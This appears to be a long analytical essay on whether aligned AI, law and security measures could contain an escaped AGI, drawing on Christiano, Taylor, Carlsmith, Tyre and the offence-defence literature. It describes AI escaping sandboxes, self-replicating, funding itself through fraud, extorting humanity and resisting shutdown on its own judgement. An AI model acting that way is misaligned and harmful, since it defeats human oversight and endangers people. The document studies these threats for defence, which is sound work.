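An AI that cannot break into a system can try to persuade or deceive someone who has access to it. Bengio and colleagues report that in experiments, AI-generated content can influence people as effectively as human-written content. AI can also help defend against deception. Mythos Preview helped a bank in Project Glasswing notice and stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal took over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls.

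The most reliable remedies are routine rules that still work when someone has been completely fooled. Within weeks, a company can start requiring two people to approve every large payment, or have staff check requests by calling a number they already have. OpenAI now requires individual members of Daybreak to log in with a physical security key, so a thief can't get in just by tricking someone into revealing a password.

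Rules of that kind protect particular decisions but not public opinion. An AI could also persuade people with true arguments, or become a friend whose advice they want to follow. People could ask an aligned AGI for a second opinion, but they would have to trust it more than the first AI. No developer can give everybody better judgement in six months, and an AGI that tried would itself be manipulating people on an enormous scale.

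### Finding and shutting down an escaped system

If an AGI escapes anyway, people have to find it, cut off its access to computers and money, and shut down every copy. The first warning may come late, as it did for OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face. Stronger containment may also fail. Trail of Bits asked one of OpenAI's security models to escape from a virtual machine, a simulated computer that developers use to confine AI agents. It escaped three times, the third time by combining three previously unknown flaws.

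The UK's AI Security Institute tests whether models can carry out the steps an AI would need to copy itself without permission, such as obtaining computing power and starting a copy on a new machine. In two years, the success rate rose from under 5 per cent to over 60 per cent. These were simplified tasks in controlled settings, where nobody was trying to catch the model. In the early 2025 tests, models could already rent machines from cloud companies, but they struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that would keep running for long.

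In 2024, METR examined how a population of escaped AI agents might support itself. The agents could earn money through fraud, use it to rent or buy chips, and spread themselves over many hidden sites. METR found no decisive barrier to their reaching very large numbers. Fraudulent business emails alone cost American victims nearly $3 billion a year, so agents that captured 5% of that money would have about $140 million a year to spend.

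Whether such a population grows depends on how fast defenders find it. Suppose each copy sets up another every ten days on average. If defenders find and remove a copy after seven days on average, it leaves 0.7 successors, and the population dies out. If they need fourteen days, it leaves 1.4, and the population tends to grow. In a simple model with constant rates, a population that starts from one copy still has a 71 per cent chance of dying out by luck even at fourteen days, but one that starts from ten independent copies has only a 3 per cent chance. Defenders therefore gain a great deal from acting while there are few copies, and from getting the average removal time even slightly below ten days. But the model assumes that all copies are equally easy to find, and a few well-hidden ones could stay inactive for months and then start copying themselves again.

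Defenders can also make it harder for an escaped AGI to start new copies of itself. A large model needs dozens of specialised chips, which an AGI can't easily hide in somebody's home. If every cloud company checked who was renting large groups of chips, and banks could quickly freeze the accounts that paid for them, an escaped system would have far fewer places to run. An aligned AGI could search the records for suspicious patterns much faster than human investigators, within legal limits. But the companies would need agreements across many countries before the escape, and one careless provider could undo much of the effort. A system that can run on a few ordinary gaming computers would avoid these checks.

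In 2025 the American research institute RAND examined three options against a rogue AI that had already spread around the world. Governments could explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth to destroy electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. They could try to shut down the global internet, which has no central switch. Or they could release specialised AI programs to hunt the rogue system or occupy the computers it needs. RAND concluded that none of these was likely to work with current means. The pulse would also destroy much of the equipment that keeps people alive, and an internet shutdown would cut defenders off from one another. An aligned AGI might make the hunting programs far more effective, but people would have to build and test them before the escape and trust them with access to much of the world's computing.

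## Whether controlling most of the resources is enough

Some of this hardening will be unfinished when the first uncontrolled AGI escapes. By then, aligned systems may run most of the world's computers, factories and laboratories, because their developers had a head start. An optimist can argue that this would protect people even if many weaknesses remained, because the escaped AGI might start with 1 per cent of the world's resources while equally clever opponents held the other 99 per cent.

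### Copying the minority

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2019) considers a case where people with aligned AI control 99 per cent of resources and an unaligned AI controls the other 1 per cent. The people can divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the unaligned AI and able to do whatever it does. Since nothing then distinguishes the AI from the other groups, all 100 should expect the same result. People should therefore keep about 99 per cent of the influence over the future.

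The mathematics comes from Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*. In her game, each of n players chooses an action, and player i receives a share sᵢ that depends on everyone's actions and on some unknown fact about the world. The game is unit-sum, which means that no share is negative and the shares always add up to one:

s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ = 1

The game is also symmetric, meaning that if two players swap actions, they also swap shares. Shares therefore depend on what players do, not who they are.

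Suppose a coalition contains at least (k − 1)/k of the players and knows the strategy of the rest. It can form k − 1 groups as large as the minority, with each group choosing its actions independently and with the same probabilities as the minority. By symmetry, the minority and each of these groups expect the same share, r. The k shares cannot add up to more than one, so r is at most 1/k and the coalition can expect at least (k − 1)/k. With k = 100, a coalition of 99 per cent of the players can expect at least a 99 per cent share, whatever the unknown fact turns out to be.

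Taylor notes that a small coalition can probably spy on a large one more easily than the large one can spy on it. Her proof allows for this, because the groups act independently and none needs more internal coordination than the minority has.

A large minority can sometimes do better than its size suggests. Suppose five players each choose red or blue, everyone with the more common colour pays a dollar, and those with the less common colour divide the money. Two players who cooperate can choose one of each and together gain at least 50 cents, whatever the other three do. Two of those three can copy the pair, but the fifth player then loses a dollar to the other four. Having players left over like this hardly matters when the minority is small. Against a minority of 1.5 per cent, the majority can form 65 groups, each as large as the minority, and secure 65/66 of the total, which is almost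 the share it started with.

### From the game to the world

Christiano calls the link between this game and reality the strategy-stealing assumption. The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources has an equivalent strategy that gains them a similar amount of flexible influence. The name comes from a proof technique in game theory, in which one player uses a strategy that would have been available to the other.

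Influence is flexible if its owners can decide later what to use it for. Money and computers are flexible, but a machine that can only make paperclips is not. People need flexible influence because they do not yet know what they want in the very long run. The assumption looks reasonable for ordinary business, since an aligned AI could run the same company as an unaligned one and pay the profits into a different bank account.

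The unit-sum condition requires the total value at stake to stay the same whatever anyone does. Christiano thinks this is roughly true of most decisions, because nearly all the resources people could ever use are in distant stars. Present decisions might speed up or delay anyone's arrival there by decades, which is very little on an astronomical timescale. He makes an exception for human extinction.

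Taylor warns that the majority can't copy the minority's strategy without knowing it, and an escaped AGI would try to keep its strategy secret. A good plan also depends on circumstances, since 99 groups cannot all buy the same mine. Christiano replies in the discussion of his essay that an aligned AI could search for good strategies in the same way and find equally good ones for its own situation, without needing to watch the escaped AGI. But it would have to be as capable as the escaped AGI and as free to act on what it found.

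Christiano concludes that the assumption is not strictly true but is close enough for people to reason as if it were, while they study how it could fail. Of the 23 readers who recorded a probability that he was right, four gave more than 50 per cent, and the median was 28 per cent. They were volunteers on a forum, so their answers show only that people who knew the argument disagreed about the claim.

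### A minority that can destroy most of the total

Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail. One is that a minority could threaten to destroy the world unless it gets a larger share.

Suppose the world's resources amount to 100 units, of which the majority holds 99 and the unaligned AI holds one. The AI can destroy nine-tenths of everything, including its own share, and threatens to do so unless it is given enough to hold half. If it carries out the threat, the majority keeps 9.9 units. If the majority gives in, it keeps 50. The majority therefore expects to keep more by giving in if it thinks there is more than a 55 per cent chance that the AI will carry out the threat. If the AI demands a total of only 10 units, that threshold falls to just over 10 per cent, and giving in leaves the AI with ten times what it started with.

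The majority gains almost nothing by copying this strategy. Each of its 99 groups could make the same threat, but nearly everything the attack would destroy belongs to the majority itself. The AI would lose 0.9 units and the majority 89.1.

Taylor's proof fails here at the step that assumes the shares add up to one. A hundred groups following the same strategy would still expect equal shares, but after an attack those shares would add up to only a tenth of the original total. The majority would keep 99 per cent of what was left.

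The symmetry also breaks if the attack harms one side more than the other. An engineered disease could kill most people and leave computers intact. The AI would lose little by releasing it, so its threat to do so would be easier to believe. A majority could refuse on principle to give in to threats, and an AI that believed this would have less reason to make them. Stockpiled masks and other protections would also help by reducing how much the AI could destroy.

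Some strategies risk destruction without aiming at it. Suppose 100 groups, one of them an unaligned AI, each start with one unit of resources. A new technology doubles a group's resources each time it is used, but each use has a 1 per cent chance of destroying everything. If all 100 groups use it once, there is a 63 per cent chance of disaster. If only the AI uses it, the AI grows to 128 units in seven rounds and overtakes the majority's 99, with about a 7 per cent chance of disaster. The majority has to use the technology too and accept a much higher risk, fall behind, or stop the AI from using it. Christiano doubts that this matters much in practice, because destroying humanity on purpose seems easier than doing it by accident, but he says that new technology could change that.

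### People as a weak point

An aligned AI needs people to be alive and able to say what they want. An AI whose only goal is making paperclips doesn't, so it can threaten people's health or food supply with less harm to its own goals. But it does need electricity, chips and repairs, which people could cut off, so Christiano does not assume that the machines always have the advantage.

An attacker could also leave people unharmed but change what they want. If an aligned AI follows its owner's wishes, anyone who can manipulate the owner can redirect the AI. People could protect themselves by talking to others only under strict controls, but few would accept such a life. Christiano can imagine putting people into cold storage as a last resort until the danger has passed, but he thinks this is very unlikely to be necessary.

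### Simple aims and divided majorities

Some aims are easier to promote than others. Christiano worries that people might be easier to convert to a simple ideology, such as making the universe as complex as possible, than to a subtle mixture of human values. Large organisations may also work better when they pursue something they can measure, such as quarterly sales. In both cases, supporters of simple aims have strategies that other people cannot copy without giving up what they care about. Christiano is less worried about values changing from one generation to the next, partly because each generation has good reason to leave room for its successors' views.

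Simple aims may also help AIs to cooperate. Two unaligned AIs with precisely defined aims could agree on a compromise and act as one, while the 99 human groups might spend years arguing about who should control a joint project. Taylor's result does not require the human groups to cooperate, but if size brings advantages, a united minority of AIs could outperform each group.

Christiano suggests that the groups could pool their resources in a lottery, with each group's chance of winning proportional to its contribution. The winner could then act on a large scale, and each group's expected share would stay the same. The groups could also divide the proceeds of joint projects, or vote to forbid certain uses of them. These arrangements work best among people who trust one another to use a victory decently. Few governments would stake their country's future on a lottery, so the other two arrangements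 seem more realistic.

Safety can suffer when groups have different interests. Lukas Finnveden, a co-author of "AGI and Lock-in", points out in a comment on Christiano's essay that a small group has less reason than a large one to pay for protection against extinction, although it benefits just as much. If the majority pays for all the vaccines and patches, the minority can spend all its resources on growth.

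### What alignment costs

Christiano considers alignment the most important way the assumption could fail. If developers can build very capable AI but cannot align it, only someone who shares the AI's aims can benefit from building it. During the interim period, at least one developer has solved this problem for its current systems, but aligned systems may still be slower, more expensive or less capable than unaligned ones.

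Even a 99-to-1 advantage in resources would gradually disappear if the minority's resources kept growing faster than the majority's. If the majority's resources double every twelve months and the minority's every ten, the minority catches up after about 33 years. If the minority's double every six months, it catches up in less than seven years.

People also want to spend resources on their present lives. If they devote a tenth of what they have to the long-run future and the AI devotes everything, the AI's 1 unit competes with their 9.9, so its expected share of the influence is about 9 per cent. Christiano regards this as a one-time loss, which the majority could reduce by taxing those who save. Wei Dai, a computer scientist, replied that even a one-time loss could deprive people of much of the future's potential value.

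The minority may also gain members from the majority. EleutherAI's *Dynamical models of AI governability* simulates AI systems that help build later ones. Some cooperate with human oversight, and others undermine it. Partly because of the strategy-stealing assumption, the model assumes that both kinds reproduce equally well. Yet in its central case, the uncooperative share settles at about 25 per cent, because developers and cooperative systems keep producing uncooperative ones by accident.

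Halving the rate of such accidents, or making detection and repair three to six times as effective, would bring the share just below 10 per cent, the level that EleutherAI somewhat arbitrarily treats as high risk. The model counts behaviour that developers would object to, most of it far less serious than an escape, and assumes that all of it spreads to later systems, which EleutherAI says is not true today. The 25 per cent is therefore a poor forecast of uncontrolled AGI, but the model does show a weakness in the optimistic argument. Even if copying works perfectly, a majority that keeps producing new opponents will not keep its 99 per cent unless it also finds and corrects them.

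### Deference and competitiveness

Dai's main objection is that an aligned AI that defers to its users may act too late if it waits for them to see the need for a long-term step. Christiano wants AI that serves people's short-term preferences, including their wish to stay informed and in control, and leaves decisions about the distant future to them. An unaligned AI can plan for the distant future directly. It might start work on a technology that will matter only in ten years, or take up a position whose importance no human recognises.

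Dai compares this to playing chess against a superhuman program. He might notice his opponent getting the better position, but he could do nothing about it unless he let a program of his own choose every move.

Christiano answered that a user's preferences can be broad. She might ask her AI to acquire whatever resources will be useful later and keep them under her control. If she believes her opponents are gathering more useful resources than she is, she will want her AI to copy them. She doesn't have to understand every plan, because other AI systems could help her judge it. Christiano uses "preferences" to mean what she would want after careful reflection, which may differ from what she says now.

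Dai saw a new risk that an AI acting on its own estimate of what its user would want might keep running when she tries to switch it off, because it believes that on reflection she would want it to continue. Christiano accepted that people might prefer to enforce obedience in such cases, to be safe. But an AI that always obeys will sometimes have to abandon a good strategy that its user misunderstands.

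How much this matters depends on the kind of contest. In ordinary economic competition, people would usually have days or weeks to question a plan and have it explained. In a fast conflict, they might have to choose between staying in control and keeping up. In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, Steven Byrnes (2022) lists people's lack of trust in good AGIs as one reason those AGIs might fail to stop a bad one. One extreme remedy he considers is to let friendly AGIs defend people without being open to correction. That would avoid the delay of human review but make any mistake in the AGIs' aims permanent.

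### Whether good values can compete

In *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) asks whether good values might be outcompeted because of their content, even if alignment required no extra resources and the AI understood its users perfectly. He separates this from the question of whether human workers can compete with AI, which he expects they can't in almost every job. AI could do the work while human values direct it, just as a parent who hires a security guard doesn't have to be good at fighting.

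Carlsmith then distinguishes two kinds of harmful competition. In an arms race, both sides would prefer to have fewer weapons, so a reliable agreement would help them both. In the second kind, an agreement doesn't help because one side wants what the others hope to avoid. His example is an opponent with "locust-like" values, which wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. A locust would burn a whole galaxy to reach the next galaxy 1 per cent sooner, while an AI that wants paperclips would rather make them from the first galaxy. Anyone who copied the locust's strategy to win the race would use up the resources they wanted.

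Carlsmith gives less exotic examples too. Some agents will lie and steal while others refuse to. The most effective strategy might involve so much suffering or tyranny that decent people would not want to win that way. Careless agents may gain an advantage because they don't stop to consider whether they are making a mistake. He also points out that about a century of success by liberal societies, though perhaps reassuring, is little evidence about all the political arrangements that advanced technology could make possible.

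One commenter on Carlsmith's talk estimated about an 80 per cent chance that defenders will have the advantage in space. If they do, those with good values could keep what they already have. On that estimate, leaving locusts alone would reduce the future's expected value by perhaps 20 per cent. Carlsmith is wary of such confidence about the physics of space warfare. He thinks the best futures would probably require restraining competition considerably, at least from locust-like systems, although he finds the necessary controls frightening. Those controls could concentrate power as much as a pivotal act would.

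We have no particular reason to expect the first uncontrolled AGI to be a locust. It might have an aim that allows for a bargain, in which case the majority could offer it something in return for restraint. Even a locust would be much easier to stop while it held 1 per cent of the resources than after it had reached other stars.

### What the law lets defenders do

Christiano adds that a large majority does not have to match a minority's strategies, because it can stop the minority from doing harm. In practice, someone must have the right to do so. An uncontrolled AGI can break into any computer it can reach, spend stolen money and blackmail officials, while an aligned AGI has to stay within the law because it works for people whom a court can punish.

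A defensive AI could work in five legal forms, each with different powers.

| Legal form | What it could do | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Security company | Protect its clients' own systems | Few rights over anyone else's computers |
| Police | Search, seize and shut down systems | Needs evidence of a crime and has no power abroad |
| Army | Act in other countries under the laws of war | Usually may not act against its own citizens, and could start a war |
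| Secret service | Act covertly at home or abroad | Discovery could lead to a conflict |
| Government | Whatever the constitution allows | Needs public consent, and gives the AI's controllers enormous power |

The last of these is an AI that carries out the functions of a state or closely advises its leader.

Suppose an escaped AGI attacks a bank from rented computers in three countries. The bank's security company can block the attack on the bank's own network, but in the United States, breaking into the attacker's computers would normally be a crime, even in self-defence. American police can get a warrant for machines in their own country, but they have to ask foreign governments for help with the rest. A review for President Obama found in 2013 that the United States took about ten months on average to answer such requests from abroad, which is longer than the leading developers' present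 lead over most of their followers.

The owner of the affected computers may not want help either. A company that admits it has lost control of its AGI can invite others in to stop the system. But a company's managers may instead insist that the AGI is harmless, or believe that it would govern better than people. Police could then intervene only if somebody had broken the law, and an AGI that gained power by buying companies and persuading voters might not break any laws.

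Liability makes defenders cautious even when they have permission to act. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and Delta Air Lines sued over what it said were $500 million in losses. Suppose shutting down a suspicious data centre costs its customers $10 million, and only one alarm in a hundred is real. Stopping one escaped AGI would then cost $1 billion. That would be cheap for humanity, but it would ruin a company that had to pay it alone.

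Human approval also takes time. If an intruder takes a step every minute and the defending AI needs an hour to get each response approved, the intruder can take sixty steps before the first response. Extra computers help little if each response depends on what the intruder has just done. People can approve some responses in advance, as banks do when they let software freeze a card after a suspicious payment, but they cannot write such rules for an attack that nobody has imagined.

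Defenders may not be able to use the best AI, as Hugging Face found in July when safeguards on closed models blocked its requests. Defenders who apply to OpenAI's Daybreak programme only after an attack has begun will lose time, while an escaped AGI would not need anyone's approval to use its own skills.

### The advantages of acting openly

Lawful defenders also have resources that an escaped AGI lacks. They can raise money from banks and taxpayers, hire thousands of people under their own names, and ask chip makers or cloud companies for help. They can publish a warning that reaches every network operator within hours. The AGI has to hide its computers and payments, and it can't go to court if a human accomplice cheats it. Each person it recruits or blackmails might report it.

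Governments are also free of some of the limits on private companies. In March 2021 Microsoft disclosed that hackers were breaking into its Exchange email servers. The following month the FBI announced that it had removed the hackers' back doors from hundreds of American computers, with a court's permission but without first asking the owners. Police can also cooperate across borders. In January 2021 the authorities of eight countries jointly took over the servers behind Emotet, a network of infected computers that criminals had used for years. Criminals rebuilt it within about ten months, and an AGI could presumably recover much faster, so a single raid would not be enough.

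Laws can change quickly in an emergency. In March 1933, during a run on the banks, the US Congress passed an emergency banking law on the day it received the bill. Before an AGI escapes, governments could also approve certain emergency responses, protect defenders from lawsuits over honest mistakes, and agree with other countries on how to shut down rented computers within hours.

These measures would let the majority use more of its resources, but it would still not control every weak point, and an attacker could choose the weakest. The measures would also give governments and their AI systems wide powers over other people's computers. To limit abuse, a law could require independent courts to review each use of these powers afterwards and make the powers expire unless the legislature renews them. Defenders could still act within minutes, but their owners would have to justify what they had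 done.

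## Attack and defence between advanced systems

Defenders have to protect everything they can't do without, because an attacker can choose where to strike. Whether aligned AGIs could keep an uncontrolled one in check therefore depends partly on the resources needed to attack and to protect each target.

### What the balance measures

The offence-defence balance compares the resources needed for a successful attack with those needed to prevent one. The idea comes from the study of war, where success originally meant taking another state's territory. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, point out that people now apply it to many other conflicts, so there is no single balance. It varies with the attacker's aim, the kind of conflict and the opponents. For example, hackers may find it easy to steal a company's files but very hard to stop its factories.

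Researchers usually express the balance between attack and defence as a ratio. If an attacker needs $3 million of forces to defeat $1 million of defences, the ratio is 3 to 1. Treating the ratio as fixed assumes that $6 million would also be just enough to defeat $2 million, which may be false. Garfinkel and Dafoe avoid this assumption by writing the attacker's expected success as a function F(A, D), where A is what the attacker invests and D is what the defender invests. They can then ask how well the attacker does when both sides invest equally, and whether that changes as both invest more.

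Technology can create a new kind of conflict, as computers did with hacking, or change an old one, as machine guns did. It can also let both sides do far more of what they already do. This last effect matters for AI because software is easy to copy. Researchers have paid less attention to it, but Garfinkel and Dafoe expect it to become hard to ignore as AI finds software flaws and controls large numbers of drones.

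### What happens when both sides invest more

Their first model is of an invasion across a border with ten mountain passes, each with room for at most 10,000 soldiers from either side. Defenders have cover, so the attacker loses two soldiers for every defender in a pass. The defending general doesn't know where the attack will come, so he spreads his army evenly. The attacking general fills as many passes as possible.

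| Size of each army | Defenders in each pass | Attackers who get through |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 8,000 |
| 20,000 | 2,000 | 12,000 |
| 30,000 | 3,000 | 12,000 |
| 40,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| 50,000 | 5,000 | None |

As armies grow, the attacker benefits at first because it can send more soldiers through thinly held passes. Further growth helps the defender, because the attacker runs out of room to concentrate its soldiers. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling.

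Their second model gives the same pattern for software. A system has N flaws. The attacker finds A of them at random, and the defender independently finds and repairs D. On average, the attacker is left with A × (N − D) / N usable flaws. If there are 100 flaws and each side finds 10, the attacker has 9 usable flaws. If each finds 50, the attacker has 25, but if each finds 90, the attacker has only 9 again. The attacker has none once the defender has found all 100.

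This average can make the defender's position look better than it is, because a catastrophic attack may need only one flaw. If both sides have found 99 of the 100, the attacker has on average 0.99 usable flaws, which means a 99 per cent chance of having found the one the defender missed. Against an attacker of equal skill, the defender is safe only after finding almost every flaw.

AI has some way to go before it can do that. In an American government competition, one system found 77 per cent of the flaws planted in real software, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If an attacker and a defender each had a system this good and searched independently, the attacker would find, and the defender would miss, about 18 flaws in every 100. A detection rate of 77 per cent is already past the point in the model where the attacker does best, but it still leaves plenty of flaws for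 an attack.

Two systems may not search for flaws independently, because similar AI models tend to notice the same ones. Garfinkel and Dafoe calculate that this overlap favours the defender. If it were complete, an attacker who searched no harder than the defender would find nothing the defender had missed. The advantage of an uncontrolled AGI with an unusual or slightly better design would depend more on whether its blind spots differed from the defender's than on how many the defender had.

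The model leaves out some of the defenders' biggest practical problems. Programmers keep adding new flaws, and people have been repairing flaws much more slowly than AI finds them. The model also assumes that defenders make an effort, but Murphy and Stone (2025) argue in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* that most companies do too little. They cite a British government survey in which only 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and 19 per cent had trained any staff in security during the previous year.

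Many such companies have avoided serious attack because skilled hackers were scarce and had more profitable targets. AI makes each additional attack cheaper, so Murphy and Stone expect these companies to lose that protection. An escaped AGI looking for money and computers would presumably attack these companies first. Attackers may have the advantage against a small company that runs ten-year-old software, even if defenders have it at Google.

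### Gaps that money cannot close

The pattern in the two models requires that a fully defended point is safe and that the defender can fully defend every point with enough spending. It also requires that, if the defender spends less than that, the attacker can find a gap and gain something from that gap alone.

Missile defence probably fails the second condition. If each interceptor has an even chance of hitting its target, and a warship fires two at every incoming missile, a quarter of the missiles get past on average. That is one missile in an attack of four, but 100 in an attack of 400. The ship cannot solve this by firing enough interceptors to block every path, because they would get in one another's way. More spending on both sides therefore helps the attacker without limit. Defensive drones might do better, since they can hover around a target and fight several attackers in turn, but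 Garfinkel and Dafoe call this plausible and far from certain. They leave attacks with pathogens for later work, though disease may be the most dangerous case.

It also matters whether a defender can close a gap permanently or must keep watching it. A programmer who repairs a software flaw can move on to the next, while a guard who finds another gate that can't be locked has one more to watch. If AI makes both attackers and defenders better at finding gaps, the gaps that can be closed permanently will run out, but those that need watching will soon be too many for defenders to watch.

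Forgery has a similar division. A bank can check a digital signature mathematically, so a more convincing forgery gains nothing. A clerk who can judge a caller only by voice will eventually face a flawless imitation. Encryption favours the defender far more than it once did. In the Second World War, Britain assembled some of its best mathematicians to break German ciphers. Today anyone can download free software whose encryption no government is publicly known to be able to break. Spies still read people's messages, but they usually have to steal the password or take over the phone.

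### Tyre's conditions for acting first

Some contests favour defenders and others do not, so the need for a pivotal act may depend on which kind decides the outcome. Eli Tyre has tried to work out in which cases someone would have to stop an uncontrolled AGI before it is switched on. He begins with Yudkowsky's example of a superintelligence that secretly builds molecular-scale weapons, and asks which features of those weapons make waiting so dangerous.

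One is that they favour the attacker. If people could build an equally cheap defence, they could do that instead of striking first.

The contest might also favour intelligence over resources. Tyre imagines two AIs that each command a fleet of drones, where one AI is 50 per cent more intelligent than the other. If the less intelligent AI would need only a few hundred extra drones to win, then having 99 per cent of the world's factories is excellent protection, but if no realistic number would be enough, it is almost worthless. The relative importance of intelligence and resources may also differ between a drone fight and, say, a negotiation.

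The last feature is that the weapons are cheap, or at least easy to develop in secret. Nuclear weapons strongly favour the attacker, but only nine states have them, partly because fissile material is hard to produce. Governments have a chance of enforcing a ban on a weapon that needs a large, conspicuous factory, but very little chance if anyone can make it in a shed.

Tyre combines these features into a rule that people need a pre-emptive act if a conflict between powerful AIs would be decided by a weapon that favours the attacker or the more intelligent side, and that somebody can develop cheaply or quietly. If no such weapon exists, he thinks a large number of fairly well-aligned systems could defend the world and punish any system that attacked. This would work only if the strongest system were not too far ahead of the next and the systems did not conspire with one another.

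He expects the rule to be met because the attacker chooses the kind of conflict. Defenders may win many kinds, but an uncontrolled AGI has no reason to start one of those. It needs only one weapon with the right features. One such weapon would also be enough to justify Herd's fear that whoever attacks first will probably win.

New technology then gives the attacker further chances. Armoured knights dominated European battlefields until longbows and firearms made them vulnerable. Even if defence is easier when the first AGIs arrive, a new generation of AGIs may discover different weapons within months. If each generation had an independent 10 per cent chance of producing a cheap and decisive weapon, the chance of at least one such weapon would be 65 per cent over ten generations and 88 per cent over twenty.

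Those figures assume that the odds are the same in every generation, regardless of what happened in earlier ones. The odds could fall if the number of useful weapons is limited. Tyre himself suggests that superintelligences might work out a long series of weapons and countermeasures in advance and build only the ones that nothing later in the series would defeat. Aligned systems also get new technology, and may get it first. A new weapon is decisive only if the attacker can use it before the aligned systems can counter it.

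Even without such a weapon, an uncontrolled AGI could slowly acquire companies and factories until it had more resources as well as more intelligence. That might take years, which would give people far more time to notice and respond than a sudden attack would.

### Ten fronts and five steps

One essay on defensive AI calls Tyre's point about the choice of front the "single domain theorem". An attacker who can win in one domain wins overall if winning there is enough to take over the world. For example, perfect computer security would not save people from a disease that killed nearly everyone.

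This is true almost by definition. The important questions are how many such domains exist and how likely defenders are to hold them. If there are ten, and defenders have a 95 per cent chance of holding each, their chance of holding all ten is only about 60 per cent (0.95 to the power of 10). To have a 95 per cent chance of holding them all, they would need about 99.5 per cent on each.

But attackers face a similar problem. The first update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) says that hackers may need to find only one critical flaw, but then usually have to complete several actions, each of which gives defenders a chance to detect them. To start a pandemic, somebody has to design a pathogen, obtain the materials, make it, test it and release it. If the attacker has a 50 per cent chance of completing each of five steps, a single attempt succeeds about 3 per cent of the time.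 The table gives the chance that at least one attack succeeds when the attacker makes one attempt on each of ten fronts.

| Attacker's chance at each step | Five steps | Six steps | Ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27% | 15% | 1% |
| 80% | 98% | 95% | 68% |
| 90% | Over 99% | Over 99% | 99% |

Adding one step to an attack nearly halves the danger from an attacker who fails at half the steps, but barely reduces it if the attacker succeeds at 90 per cent of them. Defenders therefore gain from forcing an attacker through more steps only if some of the steps are hard for a very capable AI, as buying a controlled material in person might be.

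These calculations also assume that the fronts are independent, which real ones are not. If defenders have a 95 per cent chance of holding each of ten fronts, their chance of holding all of them could be anywhere from 50 to 95 per cent. It is 95 per cent if the fronts either all hold or all fall, for example because one AI system guards them all. It is 50 per cent if at most one front can fall, as might happen if defenders could fully protect only nine fronts at a time.

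One breach can also make the next easier. An attacker who cuts off the electricity weakens the hospitals, the water supply and the laboratories that would identify a new disease. But a failed attack may reveal that an uncontrolled AGI exists and where it is running, so the AGI may not get to try another front. An AGI that understood this would look for the weakest front first, so the strength of the weakest defence would matter more than the average.

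### Six centuries of war

The writer Maxwell Tabarrok looked for historical evidence that new technology had given attackers a decisive advantage, and found very little. He used a graph of the worldwide rate of death in war from 1400 to 2013. The rate varied between roughly 1 and 100 deaths a year per 100,000 people but had almost no long-term trend, even though people went from fighting with swords and horses to fighting with missiles.

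Tabarrok found the same stability in computing and biology. The cost of computing has fallen about ten-million-fold since the 1970s, and criminals still take only a small part of the internet's wealth. Reading a human genome costs about a millionth of what it once did, and biological attacks have not noticeably increased. His tentative explanation is that every attacker is also a defender. Invaders have to hold the land they take, and hackers have to protect their own computers, so a technology that favours attack or defence may do little to change who has power. He expects AI to transform the world as the industrial revolution did, but not to enable small groups to destroy whole countries.

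In *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* (2024), Cullen O'Keefe agreed that people use the concept too loosely, but the graph did not reassure him, for several reasons. He argued that deaths in war do not measure the balance. The First World War killed millions partly because defence was so strong that neither side could win quickly. Territory might be a better guide, and it suggests a very different trend. Four states now control about 30 per cent of the world's land, whereas 100,000 years ago the four strongest groups surely controlled far less than 1 per cent.

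O'Keefe also thinks a temporary advantage could be enough. Strong states have repeatedly conquered or wiped out weaker ones, and a later return to the normal balance did not help the victims. The balance can therefore be stable on average over six centuries even if many societies lost everything in that time. An attacker who expects an advantage to be brief has even more reason to use it at once.

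The worst wars have also become deadlier. In the graph, no conflict before 1600 killed more than 100 people per 100,000, but several later ones did. A commenter suggested, and O'Keefe accepted, that this was partly because wars now involve more of the world at once. The English Civil War, for example, killed perhaps 4.5 per cent of the population where it took place but hardly affected the global rate. Even the deadliest wars on record killed only around 1 per cent of humanity, so they are weak evidence about the chance of an attack that kills everyone.

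The cybercrime figures have another weakness, because people decide what to put at risk. Banks moved their business online after encryption made it reasonably safe. If attackers had kept the advantage, the share of money stolen might still be small, because there would be much less money online to steal.

Another objection is to Tyre's claim about the choice of front. In 2022 Russia could attack Ukraine by land, sea, air or computer, but it failed to win quickly. German submarines came close to cutting off Britain's supplies in the First World War, but Germany lost. These cases suggest that weapons that give a large advantage are rare, and that success on one front often does not decide a war.

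Tyre was unsure how to answer. He pointed out that Russia could have destroyed Ukraine with nuclear weapons, but that would have defeated its purpose of taking the country. He also suspected a bias in the examples people remember. Wars that one side would obviously win tend to end quickly or never start, so the long and famous ones are mostly between fairly evenly matched opponents.

The war in Ukraine is therefore decent evidence that being free to choose the front doesn't guarantee victory, but it is weaker evidence about an attacker that doesn't care what it destroys.

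### An opponent that needs no habitable world

Human attackers nearly always want land, workers or taxes to be left afterwards, and they want to survive any retaliation. These aims limit the damage they choose to do, which explains part of the stability that Tabarrok found. One reader of O'Keefe's reply observed that people already have the means to make the planet unfit for civilisation, and that the only defence so far has been persuading one another not to use them.

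An AGI with its own power stations and robots might have no such reason for restraint. O'Keefe gives the crude example of an AI that poisons the atmosphere. People would have to live in sealed buildings with their own air, and most would probably die before anyone could build enough of them. The AI would need very little protection because it does not breathe. Tabarrok's explanation, that every attacker also has to defend, would no longer apply.

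The same reader thought how people treat rainforests, buffalo or rats would be a better guide than human wars. In the nineteenth century, hunters reduced the American buffalo from tens of millions to fewer than a thousand, mostly for hides and without wanting to exterminate it. Rats have survived centuries of attempts to kill them because they breed quickly and live on what people throw away. Humans reproduce slowly and depend on farms, so the buffalo comparison is more worrying.

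An escaped AGI would at first depend on people to keep its hardware running, so it would have to spare them unless it did not mind being destroyed too. Evidence from human conflict is therefore more relevant to the early years than to later ones. People also have good reason to watch for any AI that tries to build an industry that can run without them.

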